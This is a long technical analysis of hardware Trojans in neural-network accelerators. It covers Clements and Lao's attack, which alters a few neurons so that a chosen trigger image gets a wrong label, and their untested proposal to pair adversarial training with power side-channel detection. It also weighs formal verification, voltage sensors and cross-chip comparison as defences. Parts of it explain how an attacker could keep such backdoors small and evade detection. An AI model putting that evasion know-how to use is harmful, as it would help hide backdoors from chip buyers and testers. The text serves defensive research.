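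Side-channel measurements depend on the model a chip is running as well as the picture it is processing. In *AI Attacks AI*, Gupta, Jati and Chattopadhyay used power and timing measurements to work out the structure of neural networks running on NVDLA, an open-source accelerator. They could do this because different layers and settings leave different traces. A reference trace recorded with one model may therefore be useless for Trojan testing with another. A company could avoid this problem by running a standard test model on every chip before installing the real one.

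The circuits also differ in size. The AES circuit in the public recordings used 9,707 look-up tables, and the Trojans that Senevirathne and colleagues chose took up between 0.29% and 4.46% of the area of the circuits they infected. The spiking-network accelerator was more than four times as large as the AES circuit, and its Trojan was proportionally smaller than any of those. A detector that finds most of the Trojans in the AES circuit could easily miss the one in the accelerator.

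*A Unified Hardware-based Threat Detector for AI Accelerators* (2023) uses power traces to recognise attacks while an FPGA accelerator is running, which is easier than finding a dormant Trojan. Baltagi, Nasser and Baghdadi address AI accelerators most directly, in a 2026 article in *IEEE Transactions on Computer-Aided Design of Integrated Circuits and Systems*. Bhunia, Kule and Rahaman cite that article in *An Enhanced Adaptive Graph Neural Network (AGNN) for Hardware Trojan Identification* (2026), and their review of earlier work also mentions a technique for AI accelerators that divides measured power traces into segments.

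Segmentation suits accelerators because many compute a network's layers one after another. A tester can match each segment to a layer and set a separate reference and threshold for each. To detect a Trojan active in only one layer, the tester then has to distinguish it from the variation in that layer rather than in the whole trace.

To show that any of these methods works on accelerators, researchers would need dozens of copies of the same chip, some with a Trojan added but the layout otherwise unchanged. They would also need to keep some chips entirely out of training, because a chip buyer needs to know how well the detector works on a chip it wasn't trained on. Senevirathne and Rezaei instead divided their recordings by trace, so their training and test sets both contained traces from the same board.

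## Combining adversarial training with side-channel detection

Differences between clean chips can hide a Trojan that changes two neurons, however many traces a tester takes, but a Trojan that changes hundreds might be detectable. In 2018, Clements and Lao proposed using adversarial training to force the attacker to build the larger one. The proposal is one short paragraph near the end of a paper about an attack, and it only makes sense against that attack.

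### The attack

Clements and Lao imagine a company that trains a network, designs a chip for it and sends the design to an outside foundry. The company may wire the weights directly into the circuit to make the chip faster and save power. The foundry then knows the architecture and every weight, but doesn't have the training or test pictures. An attacker at the foundry wants one chosen picture to get a wrong label, every other picture to keep its label, and the chip to look like the original. In one of their examples, the attacker makes a diagnostic device misdiagnose selected patients to sell more of a drug.

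*Memory Trojan Attack on Neural Network Accelerators* (2019) calls it impractical to assume that an attacker has access to the model, the software tools and the hardware. This objection is much stronger for an accelerator that receives its model after leaving the factory than for a chip with built-in weights, because manufacturing a chip with built-in weights reveals the model.

The attacker first picks the trigger image and a layer, then searches for the smallest set of neurons in that layer whose outputs must change to alter the label. The search applies an ordinary method for finding adversarial examples to the hidden activations instead of the pixels. Clements and Lao chose a method that prioritises changing few values over keeping each change small, because every altered neuron needs extra circuitry. The added circuit detects the internal state that the trigger image produces and then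 changes the outputs of the chosen neurons.

They simulated this on two seven-layer image classifiers, one for MNIST (over 99% accurate) and one for CIFAR-10 (over 80%), and ran each setting at least 1,000 times. The table gives their percentages as approximate numbers of neurons for triggers that look like ordinary pictures. The attack worked in 97% to 100% of attempts.

| Layer | MNIST: neurons in layer | Changed for any wrong label | Changed for a chosen label | CIFAR-10: neurons in layer | Changed for any wrong label | Changed for a chosen label |
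|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15,680 | 27 | 28 | 28,800 | 81 | 98 |
| 2 | 31,360 | 25 | 19 | 50,176 | 216 | 266 |
| 3 | 11,760 | 5 | 16 | 18,432 | 66 | 98 |
| 4 | 15,680 | 20 | 14 | 2,048 | 9 | 14 |
| 5 | 5,880 | 2 | 23 | 1,024 | 2 | 9 |
| 6 | 150 | 1 | 3 | 180 | 1 | 4 |
| 7 (output) | 10 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 1 | 3 |

In the results, the paper's best-known figure, 0.03% of the neurons in the fifth MNIST layer, is for the easier attack, in which any wrong label will do. The abstract attributes it to an attack that produces a specified label, but that attack took 0.39%, or about 23 neurons.

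The altered networks agreed with the originals on every test picture. This is almost guaranteed in a simulation, because the disturbance applies only when the trigger's internal state occurs. A physical trigger is harder to implement because a car's camera never takes exactly the same photograph twice, so the circuit would also have to respond to similar states. Clements and Lao mention this possibility but did not measure how much the picture could vary before the Trojan stopped working, or how often a more tolerant circuit would respond to the wrong picture.

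Some of the counts are also higher than they need to be. In the fourth MNIST layer, the search changed 20 neurons to get any wrong label but only 14 to get a chosen one. An attacker who wants any wrong label could use those 14. The search for a chosen label probably needed fewer changes because it could both raise and lower neurons, while the other search could only raise them. A better search would find smaller Trojans, so a defender can't treat these counts as the minimum an attacker needs.

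### The proposal

Clements and Lao doubted that existing defences would stop this attack. They expected side-channel tests to miss such a small change and thought that monitoring the chip in use would add too much overhead. In their view, hiding parts of the design from the foundry would achieve little because neural networks consist of regular, repeated operations, and running several different networks to compare their answers would need too much hardware.

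They then offered, as their opinion, a combination of two defences that might work better together. It amounts to a chain of four steps:

1. Before manufacture, the company trains the network adversarially, which makes it more robust.
2. The attacker therefore has to change more neurons to get a wrong label.
3. The larger Trojan causes a larger physical change when it is active.
4. A side-channel test detects that change.

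All four steps were untested reasoning. The paper qualifies them with "could potentially" and "might", and describes the investigation of the combined defence as ongoing. Later research provides some evidence on individual steps, though most of it was gathered for other purposes.

### Does robustness force the attacker to change more neurons?

The first step depends on what the network becomes robust to. Clements and Lao recognised that training on altered images may not protect the hidden layers, and the bit-error experiment by Stutz and colleagues supports that doubt. Training on corrupted activations did help there, but the errors were random, and nobody counted how many neurons an attacker would have needed to alter.

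Suppose the company does train on hidden activations, and that training works perfectly. The network then withstands every change to a layer whose length is at most $\epsilon$. If the circuit can move each neuron by at most $T$, changing $k$ neurons produces a change of length at most $T\sqrt{k}$. To get outside the protected range, the attacker needs

$$T\sqrt{k} > \epsilon, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k > \left(\frac{\epsilon}{T}\right)^2$$

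The tanh activation function keeps every output between −1 and 1, so $T$ is 2. A budget of $\epsilon = 2$ guarantees only that the attacker must change more than one neuron. Guaranteeing more than 150 would require a budget of $2\sqrt{150}$, or about 24.5. In a layer of 5,880 neurons, the training adversary could use that budget to shift every neuron's output by 0.32 at once, about a sixth of its full range. A network trained to withstand that would probably be much less accurate on ordinary inputs.

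With ReLU, $T$ has no theoretical limit, and the formula guarantees nothing beyond the first neuron. The number format of a real chip limits $T$, but the limit may be high. If so, the attacker can counter better training by disturbing the same two neurons more strongly. This need not require a larger circuit, because flipping the highest bit of a number takes no more logic than flipping the lowest.

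The formula gives only a minimum, and real networks can do much better. Clements and Lao compared ReLU networks with tanh networks, using random noise as the trigger and a chosen label as the goal:

| Layer | MNIST, ReLU | MNIST, tanh | CIFAR-10, ReLU | CIFAR-10, tanh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 30 | 26 | 60 |
| 5 | 5 | 89 | 3 | 47 |
| 6 | 4 | 12 | 3 | 24 |

In the fifth layer of the MNIST network, limiting the activations raised the number of changed neurons about seventeenfold without adversarial training. This is the best published support for the second step of the chain, although it comes from a different design choice. Clements and Lao concluded from this result that some network designs are more secure than others against hardware attacks. A company could try limiting activations by capping its ReLU outputs, which would also provide a fixed $T$ for an adversarial-training budget.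 However, the effect was much smaller in some layers, and the attacker still needed to change only two or three of the ten output neurons.

### Do more changed neurons draw more power?

Some evidence for the third step comes from research that uses Trojans to protect chip designs. A company can add a harmless Trojan to its own chip as a watermark. If someone sells copies, the company runs a particular network on a copy with a particular picture, and the wrong answer shows whose design it is. Clements and Lao (2022), in *DeepHardMark*, built such watermarks from the same kind of alteration as their earlier attack. For each changed operation, one small circuit detects specific internal values and another flips bits in the result.

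Adding a watermark to an accelerator with a 32-by-32 grid of arithmetic units took 8 more look-up tables on an FPGA than the original 4,427, and raised estimated power from 0.592 to 0.593 watts. Because of rounding, the true difference could be anywhere from almost nothing to almost 2 milliwatts. In a custom chip, the estimated increase was about 0.04% for this design and 0.17% for a smaller one. All these figures come from design software, not from measurements of a manufactured chip.

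*DeepHardMark* also compares watermarks of different sizes. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, the watermark changed 0.18% of the operations and enlarged the circuit by 0.22% on average. For CIFAR-100, the figures were 1.29% and 1.72%. Changing about seven times as many operations thus added about eight times as much circuitry, consistent with the proposed link between the two. The relationship is rough, however. The CIFAR-10 enlargement varied widely between watermarks, with a standard deviation (0.39 percentage points) larger than its average. For ImageNet, changing only 0.15% of the operations enlarged the circuit by 0.99%, possibly because that network performs far more operations per image.

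Changing more neurons also does not always require a larger circuit. Each unit in the grid carries out many of the network's operations in turn. The watermark search deliberately gathers its changes into as few units as possible, and an attacker could do the same. Another group's Trojan, which Tolulope Odetola presented at a conference, disturbs the arithmetic of a single layer, and the errors spread through all the later layers. It enlarged the circuit by less than 2.36% in two image networks. Forcing an attacker to change more neurons is most likely to help on a chip that gives each neuron its own circuitry, because the neurons share less of it.

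Better searches have reduced the footprint further. In *Reliable Hardware Watermarks for Deep Learning Systems* (2024), Clements and Lao improved their method and brought the estimated power increase in custom chips below 0.01%. In *Resource Efficient Deep Learning Hardware Watermarks with Signature Alignment* (2024), they found that using an average key picture instead of a bad one could improve the watermark's measures by up to 70%.

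An attacker can reduce the number of neurons that must be changed by choosing a better trigger. In the 2018 simulations, a random-noise trigger in the second CIFAR-10 layer needed about a ninth as many changed neurons as an ordinary-looking picture. If adversarial training doubled the number of neurons an attacker had to change, a trigger that halved it would cancel the gain.

The watermark papers do offer the chain some help that the 2018 paper did not mention. If every changed neuron has its own detector, a larger Trojan also draws more power while it is dormant, since each detector keeps watching. Let $a$ be the power of a detector that all the neurons share and $b$ the dormant power that each changed neuron adds. The total is then

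$$d = a + bk$$

Adversarial training can increase only $k$. $b$ may be large enough to matter if the detectors are separate, but with one shared detector it may be little more than the leakage of a few transistors. This gives the attacker a strong reason to use a shared detector.

Separate detectors also misfire. When Clements and Lao ran other networks on a chip with one of their watermarks, the watermark's circuits triggered by mistake in 0.14% to 0.78% of evaluations. They note that more frequent triggering makes side effects such as higher power draw more likely. Changing more operations also makes a misfire more likely to alter a label. The watermarks shifted the accuracy of the networks they were made for by 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points on average. A company that compares the chip's outputs with those of the same model in software might notice such errors before it saw anything in the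 power traces.

### How many neurons would show up

The last step depends on how the extra power compares with the ordinary differences between chips. Keep the invented values from the earlier example ($s_p = 0.5$ mW for the variation between clean chips and $s_m = 1$ mW for the error of a single measurement), and suppose that every changed neuron adds 0.01 mW and that the tester averages $N = 10{,}000$ traces. The detection score for $k$ changed neurons is

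$$z = \frac{0.01\,k}{\sqrt{0.5^2 + 1^2/10{,}000}} \approx \frac{k}{50}$$

The smallest Trojan in this layer, with two neurons, gives a score of 0.04, so a tester could not distinguish the chip from a clean one. A Trojan needs about 150 neurons to give a score of 3, which is 75 times as many as the smallest Trojan and 2.6% of the layer's neurons. A threshold of 3 would catch only half of the chips with a Trojan that size, and about one clean chip in 740 would exceed it by chance. For a tester to catch 99% of Trojan chips with false alarms on 1% of clean chips, the Trojan would need about 233 neurons.

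A comparison within one chip looks far more promising. If the tester measures the chip 10,000 times with the Trojan active and 10,000 times with it inactive, the chip's own deviation cancels, which leaves only the measurement noise:

$$z = \frac{0.01\,k}{1 \times \sqrt{2/10{,}000}} \approx 0.71\,k$$

Now about five neurons are enough for a score of 3.

| Changed neurons | Comparable Trojan in the fifth MNIST layer | Score against clean chips | Score, active against inactive on one chip |
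|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Any wrong label, ReLU | 0.04 | 1.4 |
| 5 | Chosen label, random trigger, ReLU | 0.10 | 3.5 |
| 23 | Chosen label, ordinary-looking trigger, ReLU | 0.46 | 16 |
| 89 | Chosen label, random trigger, tanh | 1.8 | 63 |
| 150 | None | 3.0 | 106 |

The within-chip test hardly needs adversarial training. With 45,000 traces in each condition, even the two-neuron Trojan would reach a score of 3, and having to collect extra traces is a much smaller drawback than making the network less accurate.

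But the tester has to fire the trigger to get the active measurements, and a tester who can do that can find the Trojan without power traces, by comparing the chip's wrong label with the right one from the same model in software. The measurement is also noisier than the formula implies when the trigger is a picture, because the active and inactive runs then process different pictures and the chip's power draw changes with the numbers it handles. That difference could easily exceed the 0.05 mW that five neurons add. A Trojan that counts classifications, like the one Ahmed and colleagues inserted through a compiler, avoids this problem because the tester can show the same picture throughout.

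Clements and Lao expected the change to grow large enough to detect "when the injected hardware Trojan is active", but a buyer's tests almost never activate it, because the trigger is one picture among countless others. If a dormant neuron adds 0.001 mW, a tenth of the power of an active one, an attack would have to change about 1,500 neurons, a quarter of the layer, to produce a score of 3 against clean chips. No attack in the 2018 paper changed close to that many, with or without a limit on the activations.

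### The attacker chooses the layer

Even if training made the fifth layer very robust, the attacker could use another one. What matters is the smallest number of neurons in any layer that the attacker can reach:

$$k_{\text{attacker}} = \min\,(k_1, k_2, \dots, k_7)$$

For any wrong label, the minimum number of neurons that had to be changed was 1 in both networks. Changing one neuron was enough in the output layer, and so was changing one out of 150 or 180 in the layer before it. Training that raised the number needed in the fifth layer from 2 to 150 would leave the minimum at 1 if the last two layers stayed the same.

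Hidden-layer training might raise the count in the sixth layer, because a trained layer still follows it. It can't raise the count in the output layer, because the circuit only has to add enough to one score, however wide the gap between the scores. This is also true when the attacker chooses the label, so the averages of two and three output neurons in the table probably reflect the search method more than any protection from training.

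The chain could still be useful if the company protects the last layers another way. They are small, with 160 neurons in the MNIST network, so the company could recompute them on a second, trusted chip. An attacker would then have to work in the earlier layers, where training at least has room to make the Trojan larger. However, much of the protection would come from the trusted chip, and the remaining gain from adversarial training would still need to be tested.

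### The search for a published test

Nobody appears to have published a test of the whole combination in the eight years since Clements and Lao proposed it. The conference slides for their *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Network Operations* (2018) extend the attack to the activation functions in every layer except the output, and present no defence. *Hardware Trojan Design on Neural Networks* followed in 2019, and their later papers cite it as a demonstration of the attack. The published work then turned to watermarks, where the aim is to keep the added circuit small. None of the three watermark papers tests whether adversarial training makes the circuit larger or whether a tester could find it.

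A research grant came closer to the original idea. Clemson University announced that the US National Science Foundation had awarded Lao $500,000 to study attacks on AI hardware. The project summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, gives budget dates from May 2021 to April 2026. One of the project's four strands was to bring hardware into defences that make networks robust to attack, which could well have included the 2018 proposal. A project poster by Lao (2022), in *CAREER*, lists results from about the first year: the watermarks, a method of poisoning training data, and studies of stealthier adversarial examples and poisoning. It lists no test of the combined defence.

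Other researchers have mostly treated adversarial training and side-channel detection as solutions to different problems. *Robust Machine Learning Systems*, a survey by Shafique, Naseer and colleagues (2021), recommends adversarial retraining against altered inputs and side-channel analysis against hardware Trojans, in separate rows of the same table. *Evasive Hardware Trojan through Adversarial Power Trace* (Omidi, Khasawneh and Alouani, 2024) combines adversarial training with power traces, but it trains the detector that reads the traces and does not involve the chip's own network.

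### An experiment that would settle it

The first half of a decisive experiment needs no chips. Researchers would train the same architecture on the same data in five ways, several times each with different random starting weights:

- ordinary training with ReLU;
- ordinary training with capped activations;
- adversarial training on pictures;
- adversarial training on hidden activations with the usual limit on the length of the change;
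- adversarial training on hidden activations with a limit on the number of neurons, each of which may change as far as the chip's number format allows.

The last version matches the attack most closely, since the attacker also makes large changes to a few neurons. The version with capped activations is included because the 2018 results suggest that a cap alone might achieve much of the effect.

The researchers would then look for the smallest working Trojan in every layer of every network, using several search methods and many possible triggers. A single search might fail only because adversarial training interferes with the search, and the failure would look like robustness. They should also report clean accuracy, because a network that makes the attacker change 50 times as many neurons is still unusable in a car if it misreads one sign in five.

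If the smallest Trojan across all layers is no larger after adversarial training, the chain fails at its second step and there is no reason to build anything. This result is likely if attackers can choose any layer, because they can choose the output layer. The researchers should therefore repeat the analysis assuming that the company protects the last layers separately.

If the Trojan did grow, the researchers would put the networks on hardware in the second half. FPGA boards are suitable because the same board can hold a clean circuit and then a Trojan circuit, and because boards vary as chips do. The design should give each layer its own circuitry, as a chip with built-in weights would. The researchers should add the Trojan to a finished layout without moving the rest. Each trained network also needs its own clean reference, since adversarial training changes the activations and may change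 the clean chip's power draw.

The number of boards matters more than the number of traces. If 30 clean boards produce no false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 10%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 clean boards with no false alarms. The researchers would set the detection threshold on one group of clean boards. They would then randomly choose which boards in a second group get a Trojan, and give that group to testers who don't know which boards were chosen or what the trigger is.

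The testers would first measure every board with ordinary pictures, so that any Trojan stays dormant. The researchers would then reveal the trigger, and the testers would measure the boards again with the Trojan active. Clements and Lao's proposal helps a buyer only if testers catch more Trojans in the adversarially trained networks than in the ordinary ones in the first round, at the same rate of false alarms. An improvement only in the second round would confirm their reasoning about active power, but by then the wrong labels would already have revealed the Trojan. If testers did just as well in the first round on the networks with capped activations, a company could skip the adversarial training and avoid the loss of accuracy it causes.

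## Checking the accelerator design and monitoring it in use

Until someone runs that experiment, a company that distrusts its accelerator has to look for a Trojan in other ways, such as checking the circuit design before manufacture and monitoring the chip in use. Design checks can reveal a Trojan that came from a compiler or a bought-in circuit block, but not one that a foundry adds later, because the design files don't contain it.

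### Simulation against the software model

Engineers usually start by giving the same inputs to a simulated circuit and to the software model, then comparing the outputs. *Infinity Machine* (2026), which describes an AI research agent, reports this kind of check on a circuit that multiplies matrices. The circuit's outputs exactly matched those of a Python program on ten random blocks of numbers, a few extreme blocks such as all zeros, and a longer workload. But the circuit works only if each block's weights take exactly eight clock cycles to load, and the test didn't try any other loading pattern.

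Simulations also cover very little time. The power measurement for this circuit used 456 clock cycles, which a real chip would finish in about 0.27 microseconds. The simulation would have to run for 100 billion cycles to reach a Trojan that waits one minute before activating.

A trigger that needs a particular sequence of inputs is just as hard to reach. In *Hardware Trojan Design and Detection with Formal Verification to Deep Neural Network*, Chen, Huang and colleagues designed a circuit that recognises handwritten digits with 99.64% accuracy. They added five Trojans, each of which waits for a specific input sequence and then for a set number of clock cycles. Seven days of simulation with random pictures did not trigger any of them. When the researchers forced the trigger, the worst Trojan reduced accuracy to 6.32% by replacing the weights on their way to the arithmetic units. Another leaked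 the weights without affecting accuracy.

Random simulation can easily miss a Trojan's trigger because there are so many possible inputs. If the trigger is one particular 32-bit number and the simulator tries 1,000 random numbers a second, finding it takes about 50 days on average. If the trigger is two particular numbers in a row, the average rises to nearly 600 million years.

### Equivalence checking

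Equivalence checking can prove that two designs give the same output for every input, whereas testing covers only a sample. A program connects both designs to the same inputs and adds a circuit that outputs 1 whenever their results differ. A solver then searches for an input that produces a 1. The designs are equivalent if the solver proves that no such input exists, and any input it finds gives engineers an exact example of the error.

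*EquivFusion* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that compares a model written in PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, with a circuit's individual logic gates. In one test, the circuit multiplied two pairs of 8-bit numbers and added the results, which allows about four billion inputs. The tool proved that the circuit and the PyTorch code agreed when the output had 8 bits. When the output had 32 bits, it found a mismatch because the circuit handled the signs of intermediate values differently.

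For circuits with memory, the tool links $k$ copies of the circuit, one for each clock cycle, where the user chooses $k$. The proof covers only those $k$ cycles, so it misses a Trojan that activates later. Engineers often accept such a limit, according to *Neural Model Checking* (2024).

The work of checking a design rises steeply with the size of the circuit. *TensorLift* (2026) reports a proof for the multiply-and-add unit of Gemmini, an open-source accelerator, that covers all $2^{60}$ possible inputs. Testing them one by one at a billion a second would take more than 36 years. For pooling and convolution, which combine many such steps, *TensorLift* reports only comparisons with reference outputs, not proofs.

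Gaonkar, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of Compiler-to-Accelerator Mappings for Machine Learning Accelerators*, tried to prove that the commands a compiler sends to an accelerator produce the result the software specifies. They attempted proofs for whole operations on two open-source accelerators, one for speech recognition and one for convolution, and gave each proof six hours on a 16-core computer.

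| Operation | Time for scaled-down hardware | Time at real hardware size |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling, three kinds | 1 second (one kind tried) | 5 to 7 minutes |
| Linear layer | 7 minutes; 5.1 hours at twice the size | over 6 hours, no proof |
| Convolution | 7 minutes | no proof; a medium size took over 6 hours |
| Convolution added to earlier results | 4 seconds to 2.2 hours | 5.7 hours |

These times don't include the human work. For the linear layer, a user had to rewrite the software in 29 steps and supply 25 conditions by hand. Standard bounded model checking, which explores a circuit's behaviour for a limited number of steps, failed even on the smallest cases.

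The proofs also rely on a formal description of what each accelerator operation does. If a Trojan is in the circuit but not in that description, the proof will succeed anyway. A company would need a second proof that the circuit matches the description.

### Proofs that cover long triggers

Duque Antón, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *A Golden-Free Formal Method for Trojan Detection in Non-Interfering Accelerators*, found a way to cover triggers of any length. They use the fact that many accelerators should give the same answer to an input regardless of what came before it. Their method takes two copies of the suspect design and gives both the same inputs $x$, but lets the solver choose any starting state for each copy. It then tries to prove that

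$$x_1 = x_2 \;\text{ from cycle } t \quad\Rightarrow\quad s_1(t+k) = s_2(t+k)$$

where $s$ stands for the stored values and outputs that an input first affects after $k$ cycles.

Suppose a Trojan acts on the millionth classification. The solver can start one copy of the design with its counter at 999,999 and another with its counter at zero. The two copies then classify the same picture differently, which exposes the Trojan without simulating a million classifications. The number of proof steps depends on the circuit's structure, not on how long the Trojan stays dormant. A separate search lists any parts that the inputs never affect, in case one of them is a timer that runs on its own.

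The method found every Trojan of this kind in the TrustHub library's accelerators without needing a clean design for comparison. It looks well suited to detecting the Trojan that Ahmed and colleagues hid from FINN's checks, because that Trojan also depends on a counter. Ahmed and colleagues leave tests of stronger checkers to future work.

A Trojan that responds only to the current picture would pass this check, because both copies would misbehave in the same way. Clements and Lao simulated Trojans of this type. Many accelerators also keep weights loaded earlier, so a tester would have to require identical weights in both copies to avoid false alarms.

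Engineers can also check where data can travel. Chen and colleagues used a commercial tool to check whether anything could reach the arithmetic units without coming from the memory, and whether weights could reach the output without passing through the convolution. The tool found all five Trojans in an average of 0.3 seconds, whereas seven days of simulation had been unsuccessful. However, the same people designed the Trojans and the checks, and all five Trojans reroute data. A circuit that swaps two final scores could leave both paths intact, so engineers would need a further condition specifying the correct output to catch it. Chen and colleagues wrote such conditions by hand for each module.

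### AI-assisted verification

Much of the effort in formal verification goes into writing these conditions. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (Hasan, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) surveys how language models can help. In the work it covers, researchers use models to list the parts of a design that need protection, suggest attacks, plan tests and write conditions for a proof tool to check. Hasan and colleagues stress that simulation or formal proof still has to confirm the models' output. Even a condition that the design meets may be too weak to rule out a Trojan.

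They tried an automated workflow on NVDLA, the open-source accelerator mentioned earlier, and examined the module that receives its configuration commands. The workflow found that this module accepts every request without checking whether the sender has permission. It then produced 31 test requests. In simulation, 30 reached the accelerator's internal units and the other went to an unused address.

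This is a missing access check in a public design, not a Trojan, and the surrounding system may block such requests before they arrive. Hasan and colleagues didn't plant a Trojan, so we can't tell from the case study how often the workflow would find one. They also give no figures for the resources the workflow needs.

Other researchers train AI to recognise Trojans directly. In *TROJAN-GUARD*, Thorat, Hasan and colleagues (2025) represent a circuit as a graph and classify it with a neural network. Their system found 92.30% of the Trojans in their own dataset, and 98.66% of its alarms were correct. Trojans are presumably much rarer in real designs than in the dataset, so a smaller share of the alarms would be correct there.

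AI may also reduce the work needed for proofs. *NeuroAbs* (August 2026) describes a system that simplifies a circuit before a proof tool checks it. The simplified circuit has to keep every behaviour that could break the condition, or the proof could miss the Trojan.

### Hiding the design from the foundry

None of these checks applies to a Trojan that the foundry adds, but a company can try to make such a Trojan harder to insert. Circuit obfuscation disguises what the logic does, and in some versions the chip works only after its owner loads a secret key. In split manufacturing, one foundry makes the transistors and another adds the upper layers of wiring, so the first never sees the complete circuit.

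Clements and Lao object that a network's regular structure leaves little to hide. They did not test this, but it is plausible for the arithmetic, because a foundry that sees a grid of a thousand identical multipliers can guess what they do and how they connect.

The objection is weaker for the weights, which their attacker needs to work out which neurons to change. If the upper wiring encoded the weights, a foundry that made only the transistors would not have them. Loading the weights after manufacture also keeps them from the foundry, but an attacker can leave the Trojan empty and configure it later, as in the altered road-sign accelerator.

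### Voltage sensors on the chip

After installation, a chip can monitor its own supply voltage. When many transistors switch at once, the voltage dips briefly and signals travel more slowly. A routing delay sensor sends a signal along a line of wires and records how far it gets in a fixed time as a row of ones and zeros, where the number of ones indicates the voltage. The sensor needs no external probe and can take 200 million readings a second.

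*Methods for Security and Functional Safety in Reconfigurable AI Accelerators* (Meyers, 2026) reports two uses of such sensors, from work with Mehdi Tahoori and colleagues published in 2025 and 2026. Both involve image classifiers with 1-bit weights on FPGAs.

The first use is recognising unfamiliar inputs, such as a photograph of a dog given to a road-sign classifier. A small circuit reduces each voltage trace to a score, such as its sum or lowest value, and compares the score with one or more thresholds. Meyers set the thresholds to accept 95% of familiar pictures and measured how many unfamiliar ones were also accepted. The last column gives the best result from five established methods that examine the network's outputs.

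| Classifier | Unfamiliar pictures | Missed by voltage sensors | Missed by best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road signs | Small photographs (TinyImageNet) | 13% | 52% |
| Road signs | House numbers | 59% | 67% |
| Road signs | CIFAR-10 | 38% | 43% |
| Road signs | Random noise | 0% | 56% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs (TinyImageNet) | 50% | 71% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 68% | 58% |
| CIFAR-10 | Road signs | 78% | 48% |
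| CIFAR-10 | Random noise | 0% | 50% |

The sensors detected random noise perfectly but often missed real pictures. On a digit classifier, they missed 67% of rotated, crossed-out or otherwise corrupted digits, though the other methods did worse.

The detector used only 60 look-up tables and the sensors used 2,136, compared with 97,508 for the accelerator. Their share of the power was larger, at almost 24% of the total, mainly because of the sensors. Neither the sensors nor the detector caused any delay, and for the CIFAR-10 classifier the detector's result was ready about three-quarters of the way through each classification.

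The second use is to detect hardware faults. Meyers flipped randomly chosen weights or held some neurons' outputs constant. The detector divides each trace into short windows, compares each window's total with a learned threshold, and adds up the weighted votes. It can also combine votes from several pictures, which helps when a fault persists. This table shows how many pictures it needed to detect more than 99% of cases with flipped weights without false alarms.

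| Classifier | 1% of weights flipped | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected network | 43 | 17 | 3 |
| Digits, convolutional network | 30 | 10 | 7 |
| Road signs | not detected in acceptable time | 11 | 5 |

At 30 pictures a second, 43 pictures take 1.43 seconds. The poster *Side-Channel Awareness in Neural Network FPGA Accelerators*, also by Meyers, claims detection in under a second, which is true of most but not all cases in the table. In the convolutional networks, three to five pictures were enough to detect stuck neurons, even though the detector had not been trained on such faults. In the road-sign network, flipping 1% of the weights lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point, so missing that fault matters less.

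### Faults and unfamiliar inputs are not Trojans

These results do not show that voltage sensors can detect a Trojan. Faults of this kind affect every picture, while a Trojan may act on one picture in a million. Combining votes from 43 pictures helps detect the fault but would hide a single disturbance. The faults also involved far more weights. In the fully connected digit network, 1% of the weights is about 3,300, whereas the altered road-sign accelerator replaces only 30.

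Checking for unfamiliar inputs is an unreliable way to detect an active Trojan. Most of the network may process a stop sign with a small yellow sticker as it would any other stop sign. If a counter triggers the Trojan, the image needn't be unusual at all.

Even when a hardware Trojan is dormant, the circuit that detects its trigger draws power. This power draw is also present in the recordings used to set the monitor's baseline, so the monitor would classify it as part of the clean signal.

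Researchers would have to test the method on real Trojans to show that it works on them, with the same precautions about layout and unfamiliar boards as for any side-channel detector. They would also need to measure how often the monitor detects a single wrong classification among varied pictures. They should also say who supplies the monitor, since an attacker who designs the whole chip could disable it.

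Palumbo and Salvador (2025), in *Detecting Hardware Trojans in Microprocessors via Hardware Error Correction Code-based Modules*, tested another run-time monitor against actual Trojans that insert malicious instructions into a processor. The monitor detected every activation without false alarms and used 72 look-up tables. This is strong evidence that it works against this kind of Trojan, but the test used a general-purpose processor, not a neural network accelerator.

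Javaheripi, Samragh and colleagues (2020) developed CLEANN, a monitor with its own fast hardware, to defend against Trojans in a model's weights. It reduced the attack success rate to 0% for various triggers with little loss of accuracy. Neither result shows how well voltage sensors would detect an altered accelerator.

### Checking the weights in memory

Tampering with stored weights is easier to detect because the owner knows exactly what they should be. Large models don't fit on the accelerator, so their weights are usually stored in separate memory chips. Besides attacks using lasers and Rowhammer, *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that flip bits in this memory with electromagnetic pulses or alter the data on its way to the accelerator. Putting the memory in the same package as the accelerator makes the connection between them harder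 to tamper with.

If the operator rechecks the weights' fingerprint while the device runs, the reference fingerprint needs protection, because an attacker who can replace both the weights and the reference will pass the check. An attacker could also change the weights after one check and restore the originals before the next. If the check runs once a minute, an accelerator that classifies 1,995 pictures a second will classify almost 120,000 between checks.

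Error-correcting codes and cyclic redundancy checks are faster, but they are meant for accidental errors. A basic error-correcting code repairs one flipped bit in a word, but three well-chosen flips can turn one valid word into another. An attacker can also calculate a set of flips that leaves a cyclic redundancy check unchanged. Meyers adds that such hardware checks have high overhead and do little against faults in the logic.

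None of these memory checks would detect the altered road-sign accelerator, which swaps the weights only after they leave the memory. Checking the weights closer to the arithmetic units would leave fewer places to make such a swap, but the circuit's supplier might also control that check.

Meyers and colleagues instead check the model while it runs, by sending chosen inputs to the accelerator and comparing its power use with the pattern expected from the right model. Their poster reports 100% correct identification across different models, devices and temperatures. However, telling one model from another is much easier than detecting 30 changed weights, and the poster gives no result for detecting such small changes.

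### Comparing chips of different origin

An operator can run the same model on two accelerators and compare the outputs. If the chips come from different designers and foundries, a Trojan in one is unlikely to be in the other. Two brands of chip may still share a compiler or a bought-in circuit block, so the operator has to check for this rather than rely on the brand names.

This needs no extra design or training, unlike the several different networks that Clements and Lao thought too expensive, and it makes the comparison more exact. With integer arithmetic and the same rounding rules, the outputs should match bit for bit. With floating-point arithmetic, chips may add numbers in a different order and get slightly different results, so the operator has to allow a small tolerance or compare only the labels.

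Checking every picture roughly doubles the computing work. A cheaper option is to send a random share $q$ of the pictures to the second chip. If the Trojan acts on $n$ pictures, the chance of catching it at least once is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

Checking a random 1% of pictures gives a 95% chance of detecting a Trojan that acts 300 times, but only a 5% chance if it acts five times. Random checks therefore work well against a Trojan that gradually lowers accuracy, but will probably miss one that is triggered by only a few chosen pictures.

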